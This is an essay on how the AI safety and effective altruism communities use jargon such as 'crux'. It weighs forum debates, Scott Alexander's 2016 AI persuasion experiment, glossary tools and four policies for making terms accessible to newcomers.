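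A systematic language differs from a plain one but has a similar advantage for newcomers, who can work out a new expression from parts they know. They can do this with "extinction risk" but not with "crux". The experiment is a poor guide to what established members will do, though, because every group started from nothing and nobody joined late. LessWrong's longtime members already know their words, so they would save no learning time by giving them up.

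Larger Reddit communities also take up more new words, and those words are more likely to last. Zhu and Jurgens (2021) found this in *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change*, which followed about 80,000 pieces of internet slang through 4,420 communities. Communities that had more contact with others also took up more new words, but they didn't settle on the same ones. The study tracked slang such as "idk" rather than technical terms, but nothing in it suggests that AI safety will use fewer special words as it grows. People who want plainer language will probably have to choose it deliberately.

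### Proposals to cut the jargon, and replies

Effective altruists have debated this too, and their arguments apply almost unchanged to AI safety. *The Case for Reducing EA Jargon & How to Do It*, a 2021 EA Forum post, claims that people disagree with its author more often when the author avoids jargon.

The post gives two reasons to use plainer language. New members may nod along because they don't want to admit they haven't understood, and a vague term can hide a disagreement. "Factory farming is a neglected cause area" could mean that too few people work on it, that it has too little money, or that it lacks people with particular skills, so two people can accept the sentence while believing different things. The author wants more disagreement because it gives people a chance to find out they are wrong.

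This is one person's impression, and extra disagreement is useful only if it's about what the speaker believes. A clumsy plain version might attract objections to something the speaker doesn't believe. According to the post, jargon can help when listeners know the term, understand it in the same way and feel able to admit confusion, but such cases are exceptional. One commenter reported that their social media followers had consistently asked for more jargon, not less. But people who dislike someone's writing style are less likely to follow them, as the commenter partly recognised.

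Robert Wiblin had given a talk on the subject to effective altruist students the year before. Under *When you shouldn’t use EA jargon and how to avoid it*, the post that shared his slides, a fairly new member described feeling like an idiot and having to look things up afterwards. They asked why people couldn't say "what would have happened otherwise" instead of "counterfactual". Another commenter, who preferred a small community, also opposed jargon, arguing that the most capable people are busy and have little interest in showing that they belong. This is a good reason to doubt that difficult words will select the best recruits.

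Some commenters defended standard terms because they save people from working out how to express the same idea each time. One added that people who adopt a group's language are drawn into its worldview. A critic could cite that as a reason to avoid the language, at least until newcomers have had a chance to examine the worldview.

Rob Bensinger, the editor of the Sequences, has proposed a short list of terms that effective altruists should use routinely. It includes "crux", "inferential distance", "Ideological Turing Test", the vocabulary of probability, "typical mind fallacy" (the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own) and "local validity" (whether a step in an argument follows, whatever one thinks of the conclusion). He also thinks people should use jargon only if they are willing and able to explain it, and that someone who dislikes LessWrong's labels could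 take the ideas and rename them.

A critic replied that people should avoid odd jargon everywhere except LessWrong. The critic argued that a nuclear policy expert who hears about "inferential distances" and gets a link to a forum post will understand less than before. Even this critic liked "typical mind fallacy", because a newcomer can guess what it means.

The critic then tried to translate one of Bensinger's sentences. Bensinger had written that "on my model" of effective altruism and the wider world, certain habits were among the best ways to make the movement more likely to do good. The critic's version said the habits would probably make effective altruism more effective. Bensinger objected that "probably improve" is much weaker than "one of the best ways", and that "on my model" signals background beliefs that readers can question. He was right about the translation, but plain English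 can express both points: "Given how I think the movement and the world work, this is one of the best ways to help it do more good." The critic had dropped part of the claim along with the jargon, which is an easy mistake to make when simplifying a text.

A LessWrong user made a more general case for special terms, arguing that well-chosen jargon makes ideas easier to learn but makes it harder to take part in the community without learning them, so fewer people end up halfway between insiders and outsiders. The user accepted this because they cared more about the community's progress than its size. Someone replied that people who coin terms are often rewarded for making ideas look difficult, so most jargon won't be well chosen.

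Both could be right about different terms. But losing the people in between would hurt AI safety badly, including the academic who reviews one safety paper a year, the official who has to write a rule about testing, and the engineer who might join in two years.

### What people have tried

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked roughly three thousand readers of his blog to each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names. The four AI essays ranged from a popular blog post to a more academic piece, and one was his own draft in question-and-answer form.

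Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. The four essays it tested didn't differ significantly in their effect. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, however, an experiment of this size had about a one-in-three chance of missing a difference of a third of a point between two essays, and a difference that large would be most of the average effect.

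The essays also differed in length, structure and argument, so even a clear winner wouldn't have shown that wording made the difference. Almost none of the readers were newcomers, since only about 2% had never heard of the debate. The 38% who knew a little about it became 0.8 points more concerned, but this increase wasn't clearly larger than that of the other readers.

The comments are more informative about language than the averages. Several readers disliked the academic essay, and one said ordinary readers could not follow a sentence about the "likely convergent behavior" of rational artificial intelligences. The essay's effect also faded more than the others', which Alexander attributed to chance. But its author pointed out that it was about a fifth as long as the others and had seemed only slightly less persuasive, so it may have been a good use of a busy reader's time.

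Another reader gave up on the same essay for the opposite reason. She read that she was probably thinking a clever machine would see how pointless paperclips are. She had grown up on science fiction, did not think this, and felt patronised. Writing that addresses everyone as a newcomer can help beginners but annoy people who already know the subject.

Ordinary words don't guarantee understanding either. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), a reader couldn't accept that a machine trying to turn the universe into paperclips would be "intelligent". Someone explained that in this debate the word means being good at solving problems. An essay that warned of machines "very good at getting what they aim for" would have avoided the confusion without special terms.

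JargonBot, LessWrong's glossary tool, keeps every term and adds explanations, which early users found fault with. The draft explanation of "Bayesian reinforcement learning" described it as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning, and circular explanations like this can satisfy readers without informing them. One user didn't want any AI-written text attached to their posts. The developers also stopped automatically generating explanations for draft posts after realising that writers might not want private text sent to a language model. These reports don't show whether newcomers understood more or stayed longer.

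*Breaking the Curse of Knowledge* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for online meetings. It chooses definitions to suit each listener, because defining the same terms for everyone can overwhelm people with explanations they don't need. This might work well in AI safety, since an engineer and a lawyer in the same meeting will need different words explained.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, went much further than a glossary. It kept Yudkowsky's conclusion and his use of parables, but addressed general readers who had never seen the Sequences. The title gives the argument in six ordinary words, so anyone can disagree with it at once, which fits the aim of *The Case for Reducing EA Jargon*. Sales can show that people wanted to read the book, but not whether the plain wording helped them judge the argument.

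Introductory courses such as those run by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online, keep the guided reading and discussion but don't expect people to know LessWrong's canon. The effect of their wording is just as hard to isolate, because a course also gives people deadlines, contacts and someone to ask.

The audience for plain introductions has probably grown since then. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk that September, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Many of these newly interested people will never have visited LessWrong. The newsletter is advertised as requiring no technical background, though its introduction still mentions "misaligned behaviors".

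### Four policies

A group could keep its terms and expect newcomers to learn them. This suits a small team that rarely hires and uses the same difficult ideas every day. It is harder to defend in a public forum post or a job advertisement, where the writer can't know who is reading and confused readers are unlikely to say so.

Defining the terms takes established members little time. Suppose people explain "crux" in a quarter of its uses, and each explanation takes three seconds longer than the plain phrase alone. The yearly saving falls from 5 minutes to 2.5. If a newcomer needs only two minutes to learn the word and misunderstands it once, the time lost per newcomer falls from 25 minutes to 7. At 40% growth, the net loss of three minutes per member would shrink to roughly zero, and at 10% growth members would hardly notice the difference.

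The definition has to be in the sentence, since readers in the experiment described earlier ignored definitions they had to open. One commenter on Wiblin's slides defines "grok", a word from a science-fiction novel, in conversation by saying "to grok, to really deeply understand". *The Case for Reducing EA Jargon* also suggests that members of a group each write down what a term means and then compare answers. Established members might learn as much as newcomers from doing this with "update" or "alignment".

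Translating for each audience lets specialists keep precise words among themselves. It requires people who know both the specialist and the everyday vocabulary well, and Bensinger's exchange with his critic shows how easily a translator can weaken a claim. Every audience must also get the same claim, which did not happen with effective altruism's "doing good". Translating for each audience is especially hard on forums, where a post written for ten colleagues may be the first thing a stranger reads.

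The last option is to keep the habit and drop the word. People can ask "What would change your mind?" in every meeting without calling the answer a crux, and a newcomer can answer on the first day. A commenter on Wiblin's slides found "epistemic status" notes useful and decided to keep writing them without the label. A habit without a name may be harder to teach and easier to forget. No trial has tested this, but a team could reduce the risk by putting the question on its standard form for reviewing a release. Dropping the word is easy when it replaces a short phrase, but it makes little sense for "unilateralist's curse", which takes longer to explain.
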